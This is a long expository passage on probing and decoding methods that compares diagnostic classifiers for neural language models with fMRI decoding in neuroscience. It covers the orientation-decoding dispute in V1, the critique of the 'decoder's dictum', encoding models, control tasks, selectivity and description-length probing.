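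| Last symbol read | 5 | 2 | 3 | 7 | Final bracket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running total | 5 | 3 | 6 | −1 | −1 |
| Result within the current brackets | 5 | 2 | −1 | 6 | −1 |

Hupkes and colleagues trained a separate linear probe to predict each sequence from the 15 activations and called such probes diagnostic classifiers. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, the correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.95 for the running total and 0.52 for the results within brackets. The two sequences sometimes coincide, so the second probe could get part of its score from the running total, just as the probe in case A of the toy system predicted z from s. The 0.52 therefore doesn't show that the network stores any of the bracket results.

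They concluded that the network roughly follows the running-total method. The fit was poor for expressions with brackets nested to the right, such as (5 − (2 + 3)), which should be easy for that method because the method never has to return to an earlier sign. The network's output is a weighted sum of the same 15 activations, so the network uses a linear readout of the answer at the end. The correlations cannot show that the network also uses the running total at each earlier step to calculate the next one.

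### Did probing come from neuroscience?

Ivanova and colleagues write that the idea of training a model to probe a system's internal representations originated in neuroscience, and that several groups later introduced it to artificial networks. They cite brain-imaging studies from 2003, 2005 and 2008 for neuroscience, and four papers from 2016 for artificial networks, including those by Ettinger and colleagues, Adi and colleagues, and Alain and Bengio. Neuroscientists clearly decoded first, and the population vector is older still, but the dates cannot show that machine-learning researchers took the idea from them.

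Ettinger and colleagues come closest to saying that their method drew on neuroscience. They write that it "resembles" the decoding of human brain activity in studies of language understanding, and cite a 2015 study by Steven Frankland and Joshua Greene on how the temporal cortex encodes the meaning of sentences. In the same sentence, they compare their method with the work of Gupta and colleagues on word embeddings. They do not say that they started from either, but the citation shows that at least one of the first groups to probe artificial networks knew about brain decoding when it published.

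Köhn cites no research on decoding brain activity, and neither do Adi and colleagues, or Alain and Bengio in a revised version of their paper. The precursors they mention come from machine learning. Alain and Bengio describe a 2011 study by Montavon and colleagues that transformed the activations of each layer and then fitted a linear classifier. Adi and colleagues cite Jeffrey Elman, who in 1991 studied the internal states of a recurrent network as it read sentences. Hupkes and colleagues compare their diagnostic classifiers to the methods of Adi and colleagues and of Gelderloos and Chrupała.

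For most of these papers, independent invention with shared tools is a more likely explanation for the similarity to brain decoding than direct borrowing. Both fields took their classifiers from statistics and pattern recognition. Ettinger and colleagues used logistic regression, and so did the International Brain Laboratory with its mice. Machine-learning researchers also had practical reasons to train classifiers on activations. They reused layers from one image network for new tasks, and they built sentence vectors as inputs for other classifiers. To turn such a classifier into a probe, a researcher only had to treat its score as a measurement of the vectors. Several groups took this small step at about the same time, for different reasons. Köhn wanted to compare embeddings, while Alain and Bengio were thinking about information passing between layers. Missing citations don't prove that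 these researchers had never heard of brain decoding, and indirect influence remains possible.

Later borrowing is easier to establish. Belinkov notes that language researchers adopted representational similarity analysis, which Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues published in 2008 for use in neuroscience. The method tests whether inputs that evoke similar activity are also similar by some other measure, such as grammar, and requires no trained probe. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) proposed a wider set of tools from neuroscience for studying artificial networks. They organise these tools by David Marr's three levels of analysis (what a system computes, by what algorithm, and with what physical parts) and place decoding at the level of the algorithm.

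Both fields also faced the same problem of interpretation. Hupkes and colleagues chose a linear classifier because a more complex one might find features that the network does not use, and Tong and Kamitani had given a similar warning about brains. But a linear probe can also find unused features, as in case B of the toy system. Belinkov observes that early probing work largely assumed that a network uses whatever a probe finds in it.

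### Matching the probe to the question

Ivanova and colleagues advise researchers to state what they want to know before choosing a probe. The first choice is the probe's direction. Most probes of artificial networks are decoders, but researchers can also train encoders, which predict activations from features. The second choice is expressivity, the range of functions the probe can compute.

| Research goal | Direction | Expressivity |
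|---|---|---|
| Find out whether activations predict a feature at all | Decoder | Unlimited |
| Find out which of two sets of features matches the activations better | Encoder | Unlimited, unless a theory suggests a limit |
| Find activations to change in a causal experiment | Either | No limit required by theory |
| Find out whether later stages could easily extract a feature | Decoder | Similar to what those stages can compute |
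| Find out how activations are structured | Either | Simple, since the form of the probe is the hypothesis |

An encoder can distinguish between features that decoders recover equally well. Suppose a layer has ten units with equal variance and no noise. Nine depend only on how a word sounds, and the tenth only on its grammatical role, which is independent of the sound. Decoders could recover both features perfectly. An encoder would explain 90% of the layer's variance from the sound and 10% from the role. Ivanova and colleagues would conclude that the layer is closer to a sound processor. But as case C showed, a feature that explains little of the variance can still have a large effect on the output.

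Encoders can be compared fairly only if their feature sets are similarly complex. A list of every letter in a sentence would almost certainly predict a network's activations better than a list of grammatical labels, but Ivanova and colleagues point out that this would reveal little about what the network represents.

Ivanova and colleagues ask researchers who use only linear decoders to justify that limit more precisely. A researcher can instead measure how complex a probe must be to recover a feature, rather than setting a fixed limit on the probe's complexity.

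None of these designs can show that a network uses the decoded information, but Ivanova and colleagues recommend using probes to choose which activity to remove or change in an intervention. Even a successful intervention can leave the mechanism unclear. For example, removing part-of-speech information from an early layer may harm performance even though the network processes that information several layers later.

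### Probing language models in 2025 and 2026

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI systems, dates the most productive period of early probing to 2016–2019, when researchers compiled a large catalogue of what activations contain. Probing is now one of several ways to read the intermediate layers of a language model, and the survey discusses it alongside control tasks and causal tests.

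Some newer methods address particular limits of probes. A probe can find only a feature that a researcher has thought of and labelled. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers had scaled to models with billions of parameters by mid-2024, break activations into many features without labels, and researchers then try to work out what each feature means. The logit lens does not require training a new classifier. It applies a language model's own output weights to an earlier layer to show which word the model would predict from there.

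Researchers have also trained language models to use ordinary language to answer questions about activations. Such a model can describe features that nobody chose in advance, but it is far more expressive than a linear probe. Its answers may draw on what it learned about language in training, much as Adi and colleagues' classifier could predict word order without the sentence embedding.

Barez and colleagues also cover steering and monitoring. In steering, a linear probe's weights can give the direction in which to change activations. In monitoring, a probe reads activations while the model runs and warns of unwanted behaviour. The probe could work even if the model does not use the activity being read, just as a brain–machine interface can move a cursor with signals that merely accompany an intention.

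## What decoders of brain activity pick up, and why decoding does not establish representation

A probe of an artificial network reads the same numbers that the network's next layer receives. A decoder of brain scans has only an indirect measure of neural activity, and researchers often cannot tell which feature of the scan it relies on, even in brain regions they understand well. The most disputed case is Kamitani and Tong's finding that a linear decoder can identify the orientation of edges from scans of the primary visual cortex (V1).

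### Three explanations for one result

Freeman, Brouwer and colleagues (2011) estimate in *Orientation Decoding Depends on Maps, Not Columns* that a full set of V1's orientation columns, covering every angle, is about 2 millimetres wide in humans. The voxels in most of these experiments are 2 or 3 millimetres across, so they should give a decoder almost no information about orientation.

Kamitani and Tong proposed that uneven sampling produced the slight biases their decoder combined. Orientation columns are irregular, so one voxel may contain slightly more neurons that prefer vertical edges and its neighbour slightly more that prefer horizontal ones. If this is right, decoders can detect patterns finer than the voxels, and that prospect encouraged researchers to apply the method throughout the brain.

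Freeman and colleagues proposed that orientation decoders rely on a map of preferred orientations much larger than a voxel. They scanned three people who looked at the centre of a screen while a ring of parallel stripes around it turned through 16 orientations. Each voxel in V1 responds to one place in the visual field, and most voxels preferred stripes that pointed towards the centre of gaze. Voxels for places directly above or below the centre tended to prefer vertical stripes, and those for places to the left or right horizontal ones. The correlation between a voxel's place around the ring and its preferred orientation was 0.52.

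To test whether this map was enough for decoding, they averaged all the voxels that represented similar places around the ring. Averaging removes accidental differences between neighbouring voxels but keeps the map. The decoder stayed well above chance even with a handful of groups, whereas the same amount of averaging over random groups reduced it to chance. They then removed from each voxel's signal the part predicted by its place in the map. Accuracy fell from 54% to 20%, where chance was about 6%. Removing a randomly chosen component of the same form left it at 43%. The remaining 20% was within the range they expected from imperfect measurement of the map, so they concluded that decoding needs the map. Because they removed the map from data they had already recorded, this conclusion applies to the decoder and cannot show whether the brain needs the map.

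Earlier evidence that orientation decoding relies on orientation columns came from filtering the scans. Jascha Swisher and colleagues had reported that blurring the scans made orientation harder to decode, and that decoding still worked after they removed the broad patterns. Freeman and colleagues got nearly the same results when they decoded the position of a stimulus instead of its orientation. Position decoding does not depend on orientation columns, so the filtering results cannot count as evidence for them.

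Alink, Krugliak and colleagues (2013) disagreed in *fMRI orientation decoding in V1 does not require global maps*. They used pairs of gratings tilted by equal amounts to either side of vertical or horizontal, so a general preference for vertical or horizontal edges would have produced the same response to both. They concluded that decoding requires neither a map that spans V1 nor a stimulus with one orientation throughout.

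The stimulus itself could also produce the map. Thomas Carlson proposed this in 2014 based on a simulation, and Roth, Heeger and Merriam explained why in *Stimulus vignetting and orientation selectivity in human visual cortex* (2018). A striped pattern has a single orientation only if it goes on forever. Where the stripes stop, the change in contrast adds other orientations and stripe widths to the image, and neurons that respond to that part of the visual field receive the mixture. Blurring the edge only spreads the effect over a larger area. Roth and colleagues' model of V1 added up the responses of simulated neurons with every preferred orientation, so its voxels had no orientation preference of their own. A ring of stripes still produced Freeman and colleagues' map.

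Researchers tested the model by scanning 13 people who viewed stripes through a mask of either concentric rings or wedges pointing towards the centre. As the model predicted, changing the mask turned the voxels' preferred orientations by 90°. A decoder trained on one mask and tested on the other was systematically wrong, scoring below chance. When the researchers shifted the labels by 90°, its accuracy rose almost to that of a decoder trained and tested on the same mask. A decoder trained with the rings would therefore tend to label vertical stripes seen through the wedges as horizontal. Scanning with 0.9-millimetre voxels, which should have strengthened any signal from the columns, gave the same result.

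Edges can also mislead researchers who record from neurons. An imaging study of the mouse superior colliculus, a visual area in the midbrain, had found orientation maps that changed with the size and shape of the stimulus. Kuo, Gardner and Merriam (2025), in *Shared computational principles for mouse superior colliculus and primate population orientation selectivity*, reproduced much of this with simulated cells that had circular receptive fields and no orientation preference. They needed orientation-selective cells only to account for a small group of neurons whose preferred orientation stayed the same as the stimulus changed.

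Better scanners have not settled where decoded information comes from. Haenelt, Chaimow and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding of columnar-level organization across cortical depth using BOLD- and CBV-fMRI*, tried to decode which eye a stimulus had reached from activity in V1, where the two eyes' signals are kept in separate columns about a millimetre wide. They scanned five people using 0.8-millimetre voxels and three techniques. They could decode the eye with all three, but large veins affected the signal in each. Because these veins drain blood away from active tissue, they can turn a fine neural pattern into a coarser one, and a decoder may pick up information in a place where no neuron produced it.

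Everyone in this dispute agrees that V1 neurons encode orientation, but they disagree about whether the decoder picks up the signal those neurons carry. Roth and colleagues point out that many findings hold either way. For example, Kamitani and Tong showed that when a person attends to one of two orientations, the attended one can be decoded from V1 activity. Attention must therefore affect V1 activity, whatever signal the decoder picks up.

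### When accuracy misleads

Whether a brain scan can distinguish two stimuli may depend more on how the neurons are arranged than on what they encode. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 each fire ten times for face A and twice for face B, neurons 3 and 4 do the opposite, and each voxel sums the activity of two neurons. If neurons 1 and 2 share a voxel, it totals 20 for face A and 4 for face B, so a decoder can tell the faces apart. If neurons 1 and 3 share one voxel and 2 and 4 share the other, both voxels total 12 for either face, and the decoder fails even though the neurons fire exactly as before.

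| Arrangement | Voxel values for face A | Voxel values for face B |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons 1 and 2 share a voxel, and so do 3 and 4 | 20, 4 | 4, 20 |
| Neurons 1 and 3 share a voxel, and so do 2 and 4 | 12, 12 | 12, 12 |

The neurons distinguish the faces equally well in both arrangements, but a voxel decoder would succeed in only one of them.

In 2015, Julien Dubois and colleagues found a real case of the failure. They compared scans with recordings from single neurons in the macaque's face patches, areas where many neurons respond selectively to faces. Ritchie and colleagues report that both methods revealed which way a face was turned. In the anterior patches, single neurons also carried strong information about whose face it was, but decoders could not recover it from the scans. According to de-Wit and colleagues, Dubois's team's explanation was that neurons with different preferences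 are mixed fairly evenly in those patches, as in the second row of the table.

Decoding can also understate how strongly an area responds to a feature, as studies of motion show. Most neurons in V5/MT+ respond to a particular direction of motion, while fewer than half of V1 neurons are sensitive to motion. Yet in 2009, Kiley Seymour and colleagues decoded motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from V5/MT+. A later study found an uneven response to direction in V1 and the next two visual areas, but not in V5/MT+, which appears to explain the difference. V5/MT+ is still organised for motion. Using a stronger scanner, Pizzuti, Huber and colleagues (2023), in *Imaging the columnar functional organization of human area MT+ to axis-of-motion stimuli*, imaged columns there that respond to particular axes of motion.

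*Re-emergence of orientation coding in primate IT cortex and deep networks* (2026) reports decoding two diagonal orientations from scans of two macaques. In one animal, accuracy was 59.4% in V4, a middle stage of the visual pathway, and 63.8% in TEO, the back part of the inferior temporal cortex. These scores alone cannot show that TEO carries more information about orientation than V4, because the difference could come from how neurons are arranged in the two areas or from the blood supply.

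### The argument against the decoder's dictum

Ritchie and colleagues draw a general conclusion from cases like these. Their target is a principle they call the decoder's dictum, which holds that if someone can decode information from a pattern of brain activity, this is strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. By a representation they mean an internal state that carries information and plays a part in the system because of the information it carries. They found that researchers seldom defend the dictum explicitly, so they reconstructed the reasoning behind it:

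1. If a decoder can tell two conditions apart from brain activity, the activity contains information about the conditions.
2. If the brain represents something in a population code, there must be some way to decode it from the activity.
3. A representation is a state that carries information about whatever reliably causes it, in a format that the rest of the system can use.
4. A linear decoder works enough like the brain's own readout that whatever it can extract is in such a format.
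5. Decoding something with a linear decoder is therefore good evidence that the activity represents it.

Ritchie and colleagues accept that decoding reveals information and, for the sake of argument, the informational account of representation. The claim that a population code must be decodable can't support the dictum on its own, because it means that what the brain represents is decodable, while the dictum requires that whatever is decodable is represented. The argument for the dictum therefore depends on the similarity between a linear decoder and the brain's readout, which Ritchie and colleagues reject.

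A linear decoder resembles a downstream neuron only in form. The neuron's weights are the strengths of its actual connections, whereas the decoder's come from a search for any combination of voxels that separates the experimenter's labels. In case B of the toy system, the probe and the system's readout were both linear, but their weights were (0, 1) and (1, 0), so each used an input the other ignored. Ritchie and colleagues call linear decoders "informationally greedy" and argue that they deserve the same suspicion as nonlinear ones, since a plausible form doesn't limit which differences between conditions a decoder exploits.

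In a simulation, Tyler Davis and colleagues gave voxels a signal that was only a change in overall activity, with no pattern in it. The usual comparison of averages missed the signal, but a decoder detected it reliably. A researcher who took the decoder's success as proof of a distributed code would have been wrong.

Whether decoding is "strong evidence", as the dictum claims, depends on how often it also succeeds in regions that do not represent the variable. Suppose that decoding succeeds in 95% of the regions that represent a variable, and in 60% of the regions that do not represent it but carry something correlated with it. If a region was equally likely to be of either kind beforehand, a success raises the probability that it represents the variable to only 61%. If decoding succeeded in just 5% of the second group, the probability would be 95%. Nobody knows the true rates, but the disputes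 over orientation and motion suggest that decoders often succeed for reasons unrelated to the code a region uses. Ritchie and colleagues accept that decoding can support a claim about representation when other findings also support it, and they recommend looking for those findings in behaviour.

### Two objections

Ritchie and colleagues expected neuroscientists to object that nobody reasons this way, so they gave examples from leading researchers. For instance, Kriegeskorte and Peter Bandettini defined decoding in 2007 as "the reading out of representational content from measured activity". Other examples are easy to find. In *Multi-Voxel Decoding and the Topography of Maintained Information During Visual Working Memory*, Lee and Baker (2016) write that by decoding they "simply mean" using the scanner's signal to infer the information that is represented.

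Lee and Baker's review also contains results that give readers reason to question that definition. In several of the experiments, people had to remember one particular face or scene, but the researchers decoded only whether it was a face or a scene, which would not have been enough to do the task. In a more persuasive experiment, John Serences and colleagues asked people to remember either the colour or the orientation of a grating. During the delay, the researchers could decode each feature from V1 only when the person had to remember it. A lingering trace of the grating would have contained both features, so the result ties the activity to the task. It still does not show that people used the activity in V1 to answer, since V1 could have received a copy of a memory stored elsewhere.

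Some researchers use decoding to find out how a region's activity changes, without claiming to show what the region represents. Peter Kok and colleagues found that when people saw a grating at the orientation they expected, V1 responded less strongly, but orientation became easier to decode. They concluded that expectation changes early visual processing. Seymour and colleagues also drew no strong conclusions from how well they could decode motion, because the brain areas they studied might be organised differently.

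A second possible reply is to apply the dictum only to the regions where decoding works best. For example, object category is easier to decode from the inferior temporal cortex than from early visual areas, which fits what neuroscientists know about both. Ritchie and colleagues respond that the same rule would favor V1 over V5/MT+ as the region that represents motion. The rule would also treat poor decoding as evidence that a region lacks the information, and Dubois and colleagues' findings on face patches show that this inference can be badly wrong.

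These counterexamples all come from fMRI, where the arrangement of neurons affects the decoding score. The reply is more convincing for direct recordings that sample equal numbers of neurons from each area, as the study of the rat's visual areas did. Even then, a high score would not show that any neuron extracts the information.

### Who receives the signal

de-Wit and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their distinction between the experimenter and the cortex as receivers. They base it on Claude Shannon's theory of communication, in which a transmitter sends a signal through a channel to a receiver, which has to decode it. Treating the experimenter as the receiver is appropriate when the experimenter wants the information, as when doctors use a scan to assess whether a patient in a coma is conscious.

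A decoder and a downstream neuron have access to different signals. An orientation decoder often combines voxels from all of V1. A neuron in V2, the next visual area, receives input from only a small part of V1, so it could not combine signals from the whole area. Neurons in later areas collect signals from larger parts of the visual field and might come closer, but a researcher would have to show that they do.

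Maps in the visual cortex clearly illustrate the difference between what an experimenter can decode and what the brain uses. Neighbouring places in the visual field activate neighbouring places in V1, so an experimenter can work out where a light appeared from where the activity is. The spikes that reach a neuron elsewhere in the brain don't indicate whether the cells that sent them are next to each other. De-Wit and colleagues describe a patient, AG, who failed to respond to stimuli across a large part of the visual field but whose maps looked normal in the scanner. An experimenter could have read positions from those maps that AG could not report. The case shows that a map can be easy for an experimenter to read even when the rest of the brain makes little use of it. It does not show that position in V1 normally goes unused, because damage further along the pathway may have cut off a readout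 that works in healthy people.

De-Wit and colleagues suggest testing which aspect of activity in one area predicts activity in the next. For example, researchers could check whether the output of a classifier trained on V1 predicts later activity in V5/MT+ better than V1's average activity does. If it did, V5/MT+ might be receiving the pattern that the classifier detects. But a third area that drives both could produce the same result, and a scanner would miss any message that depends on precise spike timing.

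### What encoding models add

In a 2011 review of fMRI methods, Thomas Naselaris, Kendrick Kay and colleagues recommended a partial remedy, the encoding model, which works in the same direction as Ivanova and colleagues' encoders. The researcher describes each stimulus by a list of features and fits a separate equation to each voxel:

r = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ + noise

Here r is the voxel's response, and each f is the value of one feature. Researchers fit the weights w to training data, then test how well the model predicts responses to new stimuli. A decoder succeeds if activity differs between conditions in any usable way, whereas an encoding model requires a specific hypothesis about what drives the response. Naselaris and colleagues argued that an encoding model could in principle describe everything a region responds to, and that it is easier to derive a decoder from an encoding model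 than the reverse.

Lee and Baker describe how Edward Ester and colleagues used an encoding model to study memory. They modeled each voxel in the early visual areas as a weighted mixture of eight tuning curves, each peaking at a different orientation. With the weights fixed, they estimated the combination of curve responses most likely to have produced new activity. In V1 and V2, the reconstruction peaked at the orientation people were holding in mind, but only when the task required them to remember it. The researchers chose the shape of the eight curves, so the smoothness of the peak partly reflects that choice.

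In 2022, Roth and colleagues applied encoding models to the dispute over V1. They used scans of eight people who had each viewed at least 9,000 photographs, and fitted two models to every voxel. Both models included the position and fineness of detail in each picture. The first gave all orientations equal weight, so it could reproduce the effects of edges but had no orientation preference, while the second could weight each orientation separately. If the effects of edges explained everything, the second model would not predict responses to new pictures any better than the first.

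It did improve them, but only in voxels with a strong signal. The preferred orientations in the second model formed a large map, in which voxels again tended to prefer edges that pointed towards the centre of gaze. The map barely changed when the researchers first subtracted everything the simpler model could explain. V1 therefore appears to have a coarse orientation map in addition to the effect of edges. No decoder had been able to separate the two, because either was enough for decoding to succeed.

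The improvement was small. Averaged over all voxels, each model explained about 3% of the variation in responses to new pictures. Roth and colleagues say that their study does not directly settle which signal orientation decoders use, because they did no decoding. An encoding model can test only the features researchers include in it. If a voxel responds to something that merely accompanies edges in photographs, researchers may wrongly attribute its response to the edges.

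Encoding models also omit the receiver, because they relate activity only to the stimulus that came before it. The same encoding model would fit cases B and C of the toy system perfectly, although only the system in case C uses z.

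## Control tasks and control datasets for probes

Probes of artificial networks avoid the mixed voxels and large veins that complicate decoding from brain scans, but a high probe score is still ambiguous. The probe may have learned the task from its labelled examples, with little help from the network, or the network may carry information that its own task does not require. Researchers test for the first possibility by changing the probe's labels, its complexity or the network it reads. They test for the second by changing the data used to train the network.

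### Random labels for words

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn without using grammatical information in the activations. They used part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe takes one word's vector and chooses among 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. The vectors came from ELMo, a language model with two recurrent layers that read each sentence in both directions, so a word's vector depends on the words around it.

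They built the control task from the same sentences:

1. List every distinct word in the text.
2. Draw a random tag for each word, with common tags coming up more often, as they do in real text.
3. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever its role in the sentence.
4. Train the same kind of probe on these labels and test it on held-out sentences.

| Sentence | Word | Real tag | Control tag |
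|---|---|---|---|
| The dogs run | run | verb | preposition |
| The run ended | run | noun | preposition |
| The dogs run | dogs | plural noun | adjective |
| The dogs slept | dogs | plural noun | adjective |

Nothing in English connects "dogs" with the adjective tag. To do well on the control tags, the probe has to recognise each word from its vector and memorise its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the control tags.

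On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The nonlinear probe can memorise far more because it has more than a million weights, while the linear probe has about 46,000 (1,024 values per ELMo vector × 45 tags).

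Low selectivity shows that the nonlinear probe could have scored well by memorising the real tags, though it may not have done so. Its extra 0.1 points are therefore weak evidence that it found grammatical information the linear probe missed. When Hewitt and Liang cut the nonlinear probe from 1,000 hidden units to 10, its score on the real tags barely changed, at 97.2%, but its control score fell to 80.6%. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain probes, disables random units during training. It left selectivity at about 4 points.

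The two kinds of probe also made different errors. In names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the nonlinear probe often tagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun, while the human annotators had tagged it as singular. The linear probe made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspected that the nonlinear probe was combining two cues, the final "s" and the word's use in a name, into a distinction that ELMo itself did not make.

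### Two layers in the opposite order

Several earlier studies had found that probes tag words more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison with control tasks and added an untrained network, which passes ELMo's word vectors through a recurrent layer with random weights.

| Activations | Linear probe, real tags | Linear probe, control | Selectivity | Nonlinear probe, real tags | Selectivity |
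|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 | 97.1% | 1.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 | 97.3% | 4.5 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 | 97.0% | 8.8 |

The first layer is ahead by 0.6 points on accuracy, but the second is ahead by 5.4 points on selectivity. Hewitt and Liang argue that the first layer is closer to the original word vectors, so a probe can identify the word more easily. Knowing the word helps greatly with tagging, since most words nearly always have the same part of speech. The first layer's small lead may therefore come from easier access to word identity rather than a better encoding of grammar.

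Selectivity is harder to measure precisely than accuracy because it is the difference between two scores, each with its own error. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, show that the guaranteed margin of error for selectivity is twice that for accuracy. Their bound on this margin shrinks with the square root of the number of training examples, so matching the margin for accuracy takes about four times as many examples.

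### Shuffled labels in neuroscience

Neuroscientists also train decoders on random labels, but usually for a different purpose. In a permutation test, they shuffle the labels across trials, retrain the decoder, score it on held-out trials, and repeat this perhaps a thousand times. These scores show how well a decoder can do by luck. If only ten of a thousand shuffles reach the score from the real labels, luck is an unlikely explanation for that score.

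A permutation test cannot detect a decoder that succeeds by recognising individual stimuli. Suppose an experiment presents ten words 20 times each, with two possible labels, and the decoder can recognise every word perfectly. If the researcher shuffles the labels across the 200 trials, a word's label in training barely predicts its label in held-out trials, and the decoder scores about 50% on them. If the researcher instead draws one random label for each word, as in a control task, the decoder scores 100% on held-out trials.

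Hung and colleagues compared real categories with random groups of objects. This was closer to a control task, because each picture stayed in its group, so a decoder could have learned the groups by recognising the pictures. They published this test fourteen years before Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks.

Both methods require the same stimulus to occur repeatedly. Words often repeat, but whole sentences rarely do, and Belinkov notes that it is unclear how to build a control task for a property of a sentence, such as the tense of its main verb.

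### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel and colleagues reject the choice between a probe that reads information and one that learns the task. If T is a word's tag and R is its vector, then

I(T;R) = H(T) − H_q(T|R) + E[KL(p‖q)].

H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag before anyone sees the vector. H_q(T|R) is the probe's average loss in bits on new data, and the last term measures how far the probe's probabilities q are, on average, from the true probabilities p. The last term is never negative, so H(T) − H_q(T|R) cannot exceed the information in the vector. For English, H(T) was 3.61 bits and the paper's probe of BERT had a loss of 0.23 bits, so BERT's vectors hold at least 3.38 bits about the tag. A better probe makes the last term smaller and the estimate closer to the true value. On this view, researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex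 it is.

They also object to the control task itself. A lookup table that returns the tag each word had in training would solve it almost perfectly. Probes therefore score higher on selectivity if they are bad at memorising, although memorised facts about words are a large part of knowing a language. They also interpret the errors on names differently. The nonlinear probe was more accurate overall, so a researcher who relied on the linear probe would misjudge more words.

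Their alternative is a control function, which alters the activations instead of the labels. They replaced each BERT vector with one that depends only on the word and ignores its sentence, and measured the difference:

gain = I(T;R) − I(T;c(R)),

where c(R) is the replacement vector. The gain is the information about the tag that comes from context. With fastText, a standard set of word vectors, as the replacement, the estimated gain was positive in only five of eleven languages, and 0.16 bits in English. In Turkish it was −0.13 bits. The data-processing inequality rules out a negative gain, so the negative estimates reflect the limits of the probes and their training data. Even the strongest probes that Pimentel and colleagues could train were apparently too weak to measure the quantity they had defined. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) later argued that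 changing the labels and changing the activations are equivalent controls, provided that the change is random.

The argument for strong probes is sound if the goal is to measure how much information is present. But as Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge, a perfect probe would reveal only facts about the language. A few months later, *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) showed that relying on simplicity alone also fails. If researchers allow only the simplest probes, the best representation of a word is a list of zeros with a single 1 marking which word it is, and by that standard the list encodes more grammar than BERT does.

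They recommended reporting accuracy and complexity together and keeping every probe that no other probe beats on both. For one of their complexity measures, they train the probe on shuffled labels and score it on those same training examples, so the score reflects how much the probe can memorise. BERT's advantage over simple word vectors was clearer on harder tasks. It was very small for part-of-speech tagging but large for reconstructing the grammatical structure of whole sentences.

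### Measuring the effort of learning

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) combines a probe's accuracy and the effort needed to achieve it in one number. In its setup, a sender and a receiver both have a network's activations, but only the sender has the labels. The description length is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit all the labels. The message is shorter when the labels are easier to learn from the activations.

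In the online version, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. For the first block, the receiver knows nothing about the labels, and each one costs log₂ K bits, where K is the number of possible labels. Both sides then train identical probes on the labels sent so far and use the probes' predictions to compress the next block. The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ₊₁ | xᵢ₊₁),

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, pᵢ is the probability that a probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the correct labels, and yᵢ₊₁ and xᵢ₊₁ are the labels and activations in the following block.

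For example, suppose there are 100 labels of two kinds, and the first ten take one bit each to encode. In an easy task, the probe learns the rule from those ten and then gives every correct label a probability of 0.95, which takes 0.074 bits per label. The total is 10 + 90 × 0.074 = 16.7 bits. In a hard task, the probe's predictions stay at chance for another 40 labels before it reaches the same level, and the total is 10 + 40 + 50 × 0.074 = 53.7 bits. The final probes are equally accurate, but the description length for the hard task is about three times that for the easy one.

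The variational version charges for the probe directly:

L = KL(β‖α) − E_β[Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)].

Here α is a distribution over the probe's weights that the sender and receiver agree on in advance, and β is the distribution after training. The first term is the code length for the probe, and the second is the code length for the labels once the receiver has the probe.

Voita and Titov applied both versions to Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using a probe with two hidden layers. Sending the tags of all 950,000 training words without a probe would take about 5,100 kilobits.

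| Activations | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, control | Online code, real tags | Online code, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo's word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| ELMo layer 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

With the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags still took far more bits to encode. The variational method also removes units that the probe doesn't need. For the model's first layer, it left 55 and 35 units in the probe's two hidden layers for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random tags. When Voita and Titov changed the random seed, the model's first and second layers swapped ranks on accuracy but not on description length.

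Description length ranks ELMo's first layer above its second, whereas selectivity ranks the second above the first. They disagree because selectivity subtracts performance on the control task, not because description length counts bits instead of correct answers. Subtracting the code length for the real task from that for the control task gives 602 kilobits for the second layer and 419 for the first, which again puts the second layer ahead. Tags are easier to learn from the first layer when the probe can use any available information, including word identity. A researcher who wants to discount word identity will prefer the second layer. Neither ranking shows which layer ELMo relies on for grammar.

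Using description length still leaves some arbitrary choices. The variational code depends on the starting distribution α, and *Pareto Probing* points out that a researcher could choose an α that favours a particular probe. Researchers still use description length, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the online code as a tighter estimate than the variational code.

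### Untrained networks, and a challenge to control tasks

Untrained networks provide a different baseline. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, the nonlinear probe scored 97.1% on the untrained network and 97.0% on ELMo's second layer. Taken alone, those scores would suggest that training added nothing useful for tagging. The untrained network mixes information from neighbouring words into each vector and leaves the word easy to identify, so a strong probe can learn to predict the tag from the word and its neighbours.

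Voita and Titov found a clearer difference when they measured description length. On a larger set of texts, probes were 97.8% accurate on ELMo's first layer and 95.7% accurate on a copy with random weights above the word vectors. The online code was 192 kilobits for the trained model and 294 kilobits for the random copy, so reaching a similar accuracy took substantially more effort on the random copy.

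In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) used untrained networks to test the assumption that only the probe can learn a control task's random labels. If so, the control score should be about the same whichever network the probe is applied to. They compared two ordinary probes with a method that has no separate classifier. This method places a series of trained vectors before the sentence, and the language model GPT-2, with its weights fixed, produces the label as the next word.

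| Probe | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Control, trained GPT-2 | Selectivity | Real tags, random GPT-2 | Control, random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 89.6% | 48.8% | 40.8 | 38.8% | 35.8% |
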